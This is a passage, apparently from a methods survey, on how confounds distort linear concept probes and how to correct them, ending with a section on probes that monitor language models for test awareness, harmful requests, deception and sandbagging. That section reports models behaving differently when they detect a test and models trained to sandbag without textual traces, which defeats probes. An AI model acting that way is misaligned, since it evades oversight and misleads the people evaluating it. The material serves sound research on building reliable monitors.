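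Klein trained probes on activations from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each of seven layers, Klein averaged the activations over each text and fitted ten standard probes: a difference of means, five logistic regressions with different penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which first reduces the activations to a few directions related to the label. This gave 70 probes per pair and model, each trained on three samples of 2,000 texts.

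The training correlation ρ is the share of positive examples that have the confound, and also the share of negative examples that lack it. Klein set it to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5 the confound is equally common in both sets, and at 0.9 it appears in 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones.

Klein compares the probes on four measures:

- Decodability is the AUROC for the concept on new texts with the same correlation as the training texts.
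- Leakage is how well the score detects the confound among texts with the same concept label. It is the distance between that AUROC and 0.5, averaged over the two labels, so it runs from 0 to 0.5.
- Conflict accuracy is the AUROC for the concept on texts where concept and confound disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food.
- The confound shift is the average change in the score when an edit flips only the confound, divided by the average gap between the two concept classes. At 1, the edit moves the score as far as a change of class would.

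Three noiseless scores show how the measures differ when ρ is 0.9.

| Score | Decodability | Leakage | Conflict accuracy | Confound shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (horse only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N (horse and grass) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| N (grass only) | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined |

Leakage depends only on ranks, so it is at its maximum for both T + 0.5N and T + 0.01N. Conflict accuracy does not detect the grass's effect in T + 0.5N, because a horse without grass still outscores grass without a horse. In practice, noise makes both measures change more gradually with α, but only the confound shift estimates α itself. The shift is undefined for the grass-only score, because horses and other pictures score the same on average once grass is equally common in both. It also requires edited texts, while the other measures need only labels.

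### Equal accuracy, different reliance

Klein counted a probe as equivalent to the most accurate one if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within ±0.01. With ρ at 0.9, the equivalent probes had these confound shifts:

| Concept | Confound | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
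| Negative product review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best in accuracy. Changing the gender moved the score 9% of the way from nurse to surgeon for one of these probes and 42% for another, and a researcher choosing by accuracy could get either. Placebo edits typically moved the scores by 1% to 6% of the gap between classes.

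Higher accuracy does not reliably go with lower reliance, either. Across the competitive probes, the rank correlation between decodability and confound shift ranged from −0.61 for the restaurant reviews to +0.38 for the biographies, both in Gemma. In the biographies, the more accurate probes tended to respond more to gender. These correlations are rough because many of the probes differ only in penalty strength and so are not independent.

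Testing how probes respond to the concept does not identify the contaminated ones either. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, the scores of all the near-best restaurant probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, about as much as they should. The same probes' responses to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across models and training correlations.

Comparing the two Amazon confounds can help show whether probes' reliance comes from associations in natural reviews or from the training examples. In natural reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). If probes mainly learned these natural associations, they should rely more on negation. But at ρ = 0.9, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. This comparison exaggerates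 the difference, because removing a negation can sharpen an opinion and so push the score the other way. A fairer measure is how much the shift grew from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.9, which was 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. By this measure, probes still learned to rely on first-person words at least as much as on negation, which suggests that the reliance comes from the training examples.

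Removing the correlation from the training data removed most of the effect. At ρ = 0.5, the near-best probes for the biographies and product reviews had shifts within ±0.08, but some restaurant probes in Qwen still had shifts of up to 0.28. The likely reason is the second source of bias in the additive model, overlap between directions inside the network. The service and food directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, and this overlap predicted the shift of the difference of means with an average error of 0.11. Klein also simulated activations with varying overlap and no training correlation. As the overlap grew, the shift of the standard probes rose by more than 0.8, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

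Klein reports the most troubling case only in an appendix, because few of its edits passed the quality checks. The concept is whether an online comment is toxic, and the confound is whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. At ρ = 0.9, the near-best probes had a conflict accuracy of 0.29 to 0.43, which means that more often than not they ranked a harmless comment mentioning one of these groups as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned neither.

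### How far these figures carry

The size of the shifts depends on which edits are included. Klein used only edits that two language models had accepted, and the two models often disagreed. For the restaurant reviews, the near-best probes had shifts of 0.26 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and 0.41 to 1.15 on all the human-written edits. The ranking of the probes hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the size of any single shift.

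Each test also covers only one named confound, so a biography probe that does not respond to gender may still respond to text length or the country where the person trained. The evidence comes from linear probes on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Klein created the correlations by resampling. A ρ of 0.9 is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women, but it is artificial for first-person words.

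### Measures for images

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for image probes, all of which use outlines of the objects. These include hard accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on pictures whose background they replaced with a random scene, and the segmentation score. A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from each position in the picture, and the segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline.

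Augmentation robustness uses changes that leave the object in place, such as mirroring the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If v is the concept direction with length 1 and Δ is the resulting change in the activations, then

R = 1 − average of |v · Δ| / |Δ|

R is 1 if the change is always perpendicular to the concept direction. The results below are for probes that use the same weights at every position.

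| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | R, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average of logistic and outline directions | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Probes trained on outlines do best on every measure except ordinary accuracy. Averaging their directions with those from logistic regression is a compromise that keeps the full accuracy and slightly improves the other three measures. Using the same weights at every position also helped most kinds of probe.

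The absolute values are harder to interpret. If a probe's positive contributions were spread evenly over the picture, its segmentation score would equal the object's share of the area, so 0.186 means little without that baseline. In a late layer, each position also depends on a large part of the picture, so a contribution inside the horse's outline may still come from the grass around it. As for R, a random direction in 2,048 dimensions scores about 0.98, better than logistic regression does with new backgrounds. Any direction that responds to very little gets a high R, even if it does not respond to horses. Dividing the change in the score by the gap between classes, as Klein does for text, would correct this, because replacing the background changes the confound and keeps the concept. This combination is a suggestion, not a published measure.

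Maps of the contributions can also reveal a confound that nobody had named. The probe for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that it was detecting sky there, a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors.

### Discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a questionnaire meant to measure depression may largely measure anxiety. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske asked researchers to show discriminant validity, meaning that a test does not measure traits it is supposed to exclude. In their method, measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method. Extrapolating to probes, a horse probe built from photographs should agree more closely with a horse probe built from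 drawings than with a grass probe built from the same photographs. Klein sets a stricter condition, that the score should not depend on the confound at all once the concept is fixed.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns the idea into a significance test, which it likens to a negative control. The test checks whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not be predicting. Coston fits a separate curve for each outcome to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities, then compares the prediction errors person by person. The algorithm passes only if the errors are significantly larger for the unwanted outcome. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

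In one example, a model used test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. It passed for gender and failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of the students. However, 93% of the students were white, which alone could produce such a result. An uninformative score would give every student a 93% probability of being white, so the log loss for each white student would be −ln 0.93 = 0.07. For an outcome that splits the students in half, the loss would be 0.69. Coston argues that fitting separate curves removes the effect of such base rates, but it does not make rare and common events equally hard to predict. The AUROC does not have this problem, and it supports the concern about race. It was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar exam.

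A probe can pass Coston's test and still partly measure the confound. If grass is equally common with and without horses, the score T + 0.5N has an AUROC of 1 for horses and 0.75 for grass, so it predicts horses better and passes. The test is suited to catching a probe that mainly measures the wrong thing, while the confound shift also detects a smaller contribution from the confound.

### Rebalancing the examples and choosing among probes

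The most direct fix is to make the confound equally common in both sets, and Klein's results at ρ = 0.5 show that this works well when the directions overlap only slightly. If new pictures are hard to find, the researcher can reweight the existing ones. For example, 80% of the horse photographs might show grass, but only 5 of the 50 negatives. Giving each of those 5 a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and each of the other 45 a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 removes grass from the difference of means.

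Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. These weighted negatives give only about as much precision as 8 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). The 5 meadows also carry 80% of the total weight, so if 3 of them contain cows, the direction will point away from cows. Reweighting can't be used at all if no negative shows grass.

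Reweighting can also fail for classifiers. A probe trained to convergence without a regularization penalty approaches the widest-margin boundary if it can separate the training sets perfectly. That boundary depends on where the closest examples lie, not on their weights. Perfect separation is common, and all 148 concepts that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested were perfectly separable in training. In such cases, the researcher has to use a penalty, or add and remove pictures instead of reweighting them.

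Another option is to train many probes and choose the one with the best conflict accuracy on a development set. This needs labels for the confound but no edited texts. Klein compared it with the usual method of choosing by decodability, first among the standard probes and then after adding probes with the confound's direction projected out. The table gives the confound shift on test texts at ρ = 0.9, for Qwen and then Gemma.

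| Confound | Best decodability | Best conflict accuracy | Same, with projected probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| First person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 for the standard probes and 0.007 for the projected ones. Choosing the lowest leakage instead was less reliable and increased the shift for negation, perhaps because leakage can be high even when the amount of confound is tiny. Conflict accuracy can also mislead, because a score of −N, which measures only the absence of the confound, gets a perfect 1. Researchers who use it should therefore always check ordinary accuracy as well.

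*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proposes a related measure that adjusts for how difficult the conflicting examples are. It compares the probe's accuracy on them with that of a clean probe, trained on examples that all have the same value of the confound:

spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy / clean probe's accuracy)|

If a horse probe classifies 60% of the conflicting pictures correctly and a probe trained only on pictures with grass classifies 80% of them correctly, the horse probe's spuriousness is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. If both probes have low accuracy, for instance because the horses are far away, that does not by itself raise the horse probe's spuriousness.

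### Projecting out the confound

Projection removes the confound's direction from the activations before the researcher trains the probe. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing towards grass, each list of activations h becomes

h′ = h − (u · h)u

Two methods from language research made this approach popular. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a classifier for the confound, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear classifier can find the confound. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one step. For a yes-or-no confound it computes

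h′ = h − s · [s · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [s · Σ⁻¹s]

Here s is the difference between the average activations with and without the confound, μ is the overall average activation, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the confound from them better than a constant guess would. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove a recorded confounder from document embeddings.

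Both methods can do harm if the confound and the concept are correlated in the examples used to estimate the confound's direction. Suppose there are equal numbers of horse pictures and negatives, with grass in 80% of the horse pictures and 10% of the negatives, and that the horse vector a and the grass vector b are perpendicular and of length 1. Horses then appear in 89% of the pictures with grass and 18% of those without, so the difference between the averages of these two groups is s = b + 0.71a, which is partly a horse direction. Projecting out s leaves a single direction in the plane of a and b, along which a horse raises the score by 0.82 and grass lowers it by 0.58, so a probe that used to favour grass now penalises it.

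A more refined projection does not solve this. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that any two projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions from a linear classifier trained afterwards without a penalty, so the result depends on which direction is removed. Klein avoided the problem by computing the confound's direction separately within each concept class, for example by comparing male surgeons with female surgeons and male nurses with female nurses. In the additive model, this gives exactly b.

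With that precaution, projection helped. In Qwen, the shift for gender fell from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and the shift for the opinion of the food fell from 0.83 to 0.34. Neither shift reached zero, probably because rewriting a text changes more in the activations than an average difference captures.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* shows that INLP can damage a classifier when used without the precaution. The study started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so a perfect removal method would have left their predictions unchanged. Yet in a task about contradictory sentences, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation above zero. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because in one experiment with synthetic sentences, the classifier relied more on the unwanted attribute partway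 through the process than at the start.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure in the language model BERT. They tried to remove the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and checked the result with separate probes, trained on data without the correlation. On a scale from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for removing the subject's number and 0.78 for leaving another noun's number intact. The 0.33 may somewhat understate how well INLP removed the subject's number. Removal counted as complete only if the checking probe gave singular and plural equal probability, but that probe was never trained on activations without a number, because every subject in English is singular or plural.

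### What projection costs when directions overlap

If the horse direction a and the grass direction b overlap, removing b also removes part of a, even when the estimate of b is perfect. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) point out in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that if the cosine between the two is c, a fraction 1 − c² of a's squared length remains. They also prove that an oblique projection that removes b and keeps a at full length must stretch some other activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²).

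The next table adds an example in which the noise is equal in all directions. Before projection, pictures of horses score two standard deviations above other pictures, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

| Cosine c | Horse length left | AUROC after projection | Minimum stretch to keep full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
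| 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | impossible |

The rows for 0.65 and 0.83 correspond to the overlap between service and food in Klein's restaurant reviews. Klein's probes lost far less accuracy than in these rows, as expected when a concept is easy to read. If horses started six standard deviations above other pictures, a cosine of 0.83 would still leave an AUROC of 0.99. Projection therefore reduces accuracy less when a concept stands out clearly than when it is faint.

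Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in small networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers. They placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. LEACE lowered the AUROC for B from 0.85 to 0.50, as intended, but it also more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. In such a network, an input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same activations as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. No probe could tell these inputs apart, whichever negative examples were chosen.

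Holstege and colleagues developed SPLICE, a projection that removes the confound and preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label. They tried to stop language models from associating professions with "he" or "she" by stereotype (as with "plumber") while keeping factual gender (as with "waitress"). In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one unit of factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 before any projection, by 12.1 after LEACE and by 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the effect rather than preserving it. By their theorem, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE disappears when the researcher trains a new probe on the projected activations without a regularization penalty.

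Newer methods also remove information that only nonlinear classifiers can find. In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) tries to limit damage to correlated concepts by keeping edited activations close to ones that natural inputs produce. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that no method can both perfectly remove a confound and perfectly preserve the content worth keeping if that content itself reveals the confound.

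### Correcting the direction afterwards

A researcher can also correct the directions after they have been trained, without changing the activations. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train the directions for many concepts together, with a penalty on every pair that is not perpendicular. In photographs of celebrities, "beard" and "necktie" initially had similar directions because both are common in pictures of men. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular and their AUROCs had hardly changed.

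Whether the new directions are more accurate depends on the angle between the network's true horse and grass directions. If the true directions are perpendicular and both estimates tilt equally towards each other, making the estimates perpendicular corrects both. But if the true directions have a cosine of 0.3, making the estimates perpendicular turns each about 9 degrees away from its true direction. We cannot tell these cases apart from the stable AUROC, for the reason Klein's two scores illustrate.

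Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues corrected their directions with the probes they had trained on false positives. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the repaired direction is

v_repaired = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp

where v_fp is the false-positive direction. Nobody has to name the confound for this. At the average cosine of 0.62 between the two directions, the subtraction removes 38% of the original direction's squared length. If the false positives include horse-like statues, for example, their direction might be proportional to b + 0.3a. Subtracting it from a + 0.7b leaves a direction proportional to a − 0.3b, so the score now falls when grass appears, by 30% of what a horse adds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not include the repaired directions in their comparison of hard accuracy and segmentation scores. Measuring the hard accuracy before and after the subtraction would show whether the repair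 helped, provided that the backgrounds differ from those in the false positives.

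## Probes for test awareness, refusal and deception

Researchers build concept probes to monitor language models for things that may not show in the text. Common targets are test awareness (whether the model treats a prompt as a test), harmful requests and deception. The negative examples for these probes are ordinary prompts or honest answers, and choosing them poorly can produce a monitor that flags people who write fiction and misses real lies.

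### One test prompt against three ordinary ones

Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Several groups have therefore built test-awareness directions by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. They score a direction by how well it separates new test prompts from new user requests, and some compare these scores across models to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

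In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined how much the wording of evaluation and deployment prompts matters. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, put the same task texts into all of them, and obtained one direction per evaluation-deployment pair, or 36 per model. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. It ignores sign, so a direction that ranks every user request above every test prompt would also get the top score.

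Across the 36 directions, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Changing only the negative framing was enough to reverse the correlation's sign. In all three rows below, the positive framing describes a trial that an oversight team is watching.

| Negative framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
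|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Each negative framing includes a statement that nobody is grading the exchange, but it also describes a particular kind of work. The directions may therefore resemble relative CAVs that contrast "supervised trial" with "agent at work" in one case and with "private chat" in another.

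The wide range of correlations is weaker evidence than it looks. If four normally distributed scores have no relation to model size, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely, so 36 independent attempts would typically produce extremes near ±0.95. Noël provides better evidence by splitting the test items into random halves and computing each framing pair's slope in both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller number of items in each half. The trends are therefore stable reactions of these four models to particular wordings, not noise from the test items.

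### How far the directions disagree

Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37. A single task text gave almost the same direction as the full set, so adding more texts hardly helps.

The 0.37 average includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27% of the directions' variance to a part common to all directions, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These percentages imply a cosine of about 0.67 for directions that share an evaluation framing, 0.59 for directions that share a deployment framing, and 0.27 for directions that share neither.

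Matching the rest of the prompt rules out some confounds but does not remove this dependence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. But Noël's directions differed even though the task texts were identical, because the researcher also has to decide what counts as a test and what counts as ordinary use.

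Noël then divided the variance of the scores among the models, framings, test items and their interactions. Differences between models accounted for 0.8%. The framings also changed the order of the models, so a researcher cannot correct for them by subtracting a constant. The reliability of a comparison between models is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(rest)/(kn)]

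for k framing pairs and n blocks of test items. It was 0.018 with one of each, where 1 would mean a perfectly reliable comparison. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings, with the number of items used in the study, would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine framing pairs would give a reliability of 0.8 if models differ as much as published scores suggest.

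These coefficients come from four models in one family. Noël repeated the experiment with six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, and the correlations again ranged from negative to positive (−0.62 to +1.00 for Qwen3 and −0.84 to +1.00 for OLMo-2). But the models' share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so the 0.8% is not a general figure. Noël also wrote the framings for this experiment, and they may vary more or less than those other researchers would choose. The results show that one pair of framings is a poor way to compare models' test awareness, not that models lack it.

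### A test set that gives away the answer

Noël scored the directions on 400 prompts from a public dataset that other studies also use. The positives are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the negatives are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for the tests and "write" and "me" for the requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Noël points out that comparing the classifier with the probes is unfair, because the classifier learned from the test set's labels and the probes did not. The result still shows that a direction could score well by tracking format.

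Noël therefore measured what a direction without the concept would score. Each published direction was the difference between two versions of a question, averaged over 204 pairs. Noël reversed the sign of randomly chosen differences before averaging, a form of label permutation, and still took the best layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, these permuted directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. One model beat its permuted directions by more than two standard deviations under one format, and two other models did under the other format, so no model did under both. The released code does not record which format produced the published numbers.

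Noël reanalysed two studies of test awareness and model size. One of them, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), had reported that awareness rises with size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.600. Subtracting the advantage of choosing the best layer lowered the correlation only to 0.561, so the trend held. Noël did not run the permuted-direction check on those models, which go up to 70 billion parameters. Changing the framing reversed the trend in Noël's own experiment, but this has not been tested on these models.

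Manek (2026) reported that the layer with the highest score shifts with model size. The evidence does not support this claim, because the scores were nearly equal across many layers. Resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. The best layer may still shift with model size, but the method cannot locate it precisely enough to tell.

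### Adding ordinary requests in test format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tried to separate format from context by adding look-alikes to a probe's training set. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and four kinds of prompt. A standard probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests of similar length. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt.

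| Prompt | Intended label | Standard probe says "test" | Probe trained on all four says "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening line of a benchmark dialogue | Test | 0% | 100% |
| User request | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
| User request in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had mostly learned format. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without changing their structure produced almost no false positives, so formality does not explain the 94.5%.

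The second probe's success is harder to interpret because both kinds of ordinary prompt come from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and neither kind of test prompt does. A probe that recognised the subjects people raise on ShareGPT could produce the same results. The opening line of a dialogue may also contain no sign of a test, so the 100% may reflect where the line came from. Devbunova describes these lines as an approximation. Testing the probe on requests from a different collection, some of them in benchmark format, would help distinguish these explanations.

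### Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes

Probes for harmful requests have a similar problem with sentence structure. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained SVMs to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. A classifier based on short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites, depending on the model and training data. In two of the datasets, when GPT-4o also changed the structure, the rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", in 40% to 80% of cases.

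Some of the rewrites were odd, which may have contributed to the errors. The rewriting instructions asked for similar-sounding replacements and suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A placebo edit would make equally odd substitutions in ordinary instructions. The prompts with alarming words do not depend on these rewrites, so they are cleaner evidence that vocabulary affects the probes.

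The probes also missed most harmful requests from two other standard datasets, catching at most 31% of those in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The probes had therefore learned something other than harmfulness, even though the models could recognise it.

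*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect of vocabulary. Removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. Losing information would only have lowered it to about 0.5, the level of chance, so the removal must have affected the malicious and harmless prompts differently. The result shows that the probes depend heavily on wording, though the activations may still contain information about intent. In a pilot study, training on malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made the probes more robust.

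Probes for refusal usually contrast harmful and harmless instructions. In Noël's data, a word counter separated these two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as for test awareness. Noël also compared probes with permuted directions for 11 combinations of model and concept, covering test awareness and refusal. The probe beat the permuted directions by more than two standard deviations in only three of them.

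### Matched statements and a meaningless word

Negation can match harmful and safe statements almost word for word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wrote 625 pairs in which one statement negates the other. The word "not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so detecting it barely helps a probe tell them apart. A second dataset has 622 pairs, some worded more freely, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

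In the control dataset, the meaningless string "ttt" replaces "not", so "are not inferior" becomes "are ttt inferior". This keeps a word in the same place but removes the negation, much as a laboratory control might inactivate an ingredient.

Their probe learns without labels. They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement and look for a score that gives the two versions opposite answers. They then compute a contradiction index:

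C = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

Here p is the probe's score, between 0 and 1. The index is high if the probe gives two opposing statements both high scores or both low scores. In the larger models, the index differed by 0.32 on average between the datasets with "not" and with "ttt", but by only 0.07 between negated and freely worded pairs. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the probe responds to the meaning of the negation, not just the surface pattern.

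The replacement both removes a negation and adds a nonsense word. Keeping "not" and adding "ttt" beside it would measure the effect of the nonsense word alone. The separation was also modest. In layers where the probe classified at least 75% of statements correctly, the median contradiction index was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that always answered 0.5.

### When is role play a lie?

To train a deception probe, researchers typically have a model state a fact while pretending to be an honest person, then state it again while pretending to be a deceptive one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes with different prompt pairs, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC for Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and 4.5%. Because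 the honest and deceptive prompts changed together, the experiment does not show how much of the prompt pair's effect came from the honest prompts, which are the negatives.

Natarajan and colleagues also describe earlier findings that these probes often flag fiction and role play. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on similar cases, in which the model made false statements as obvious sarcasm, spoke as a medieval peasant, translated a deceptive line or recited one as an actor. The researchers labelled all these answers honest, and the probes often had high false-positive rates. The researchers recommend testing a deception probe on false but non-deceptive outputs as a negative control.

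von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give role play the opposite label. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. If the character's answer contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, they counted it as a lie, because it could mislead a user whatever the reason for it.

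A probe that gives a high deception score to a model's false claims while it plays a medieval physician passes this test but fails the one by Gupta and colleagues. The researcher has to decide whether to count role play as a positive or a negative, based on what the probe is for. Role play is a positive if the probe is meant to stop false medical advice from reaching users, but most role play is a negative if the probe is meant to detect a model that is trying to mislead its developers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the correct label is unclear even with that purpose in mind when researchers instruct a model to play a deceiver, since the model may only be following instructions.

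### Putting both answers under the same prompt

After settling on a definition, von Klinski and colleagues tested what lie detectors had learned. In their first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers followed a character prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. In the second, both true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

They also tested whether the probes confused truth with obedience. They asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

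| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes no longer seemed useful once the prompts were matched. The third still did, but in the bracket test it ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a correct answer that disobeyed them about 90% of the time.

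The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added training questions that came with an order to answer wrongly. Each question appeared with both its true and its false answer, labelled by truth, so the answers that obeyed the order were labelled false. The perfect score in the bracket test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove that confound. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 with matched prompts is better evidence, although they also added a third subject, chemical symbols, to the training facts.

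In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and on the tests for likelihood and for a character's beliefs. But its AUROC was 0.171 with matched character prompts, so something those three tests don't cover must have caused the failure.

### Detecting what the text does not show

A probe is most useful when it detects something that a person reading the text would miss. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested whether probes can do this for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. System prompts or written reasoning often reveal such behaviour. Removing this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

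The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. In these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89. These models may differ from those in the unfiltered tests in more than what they write, but the filtering results show the same pattern.

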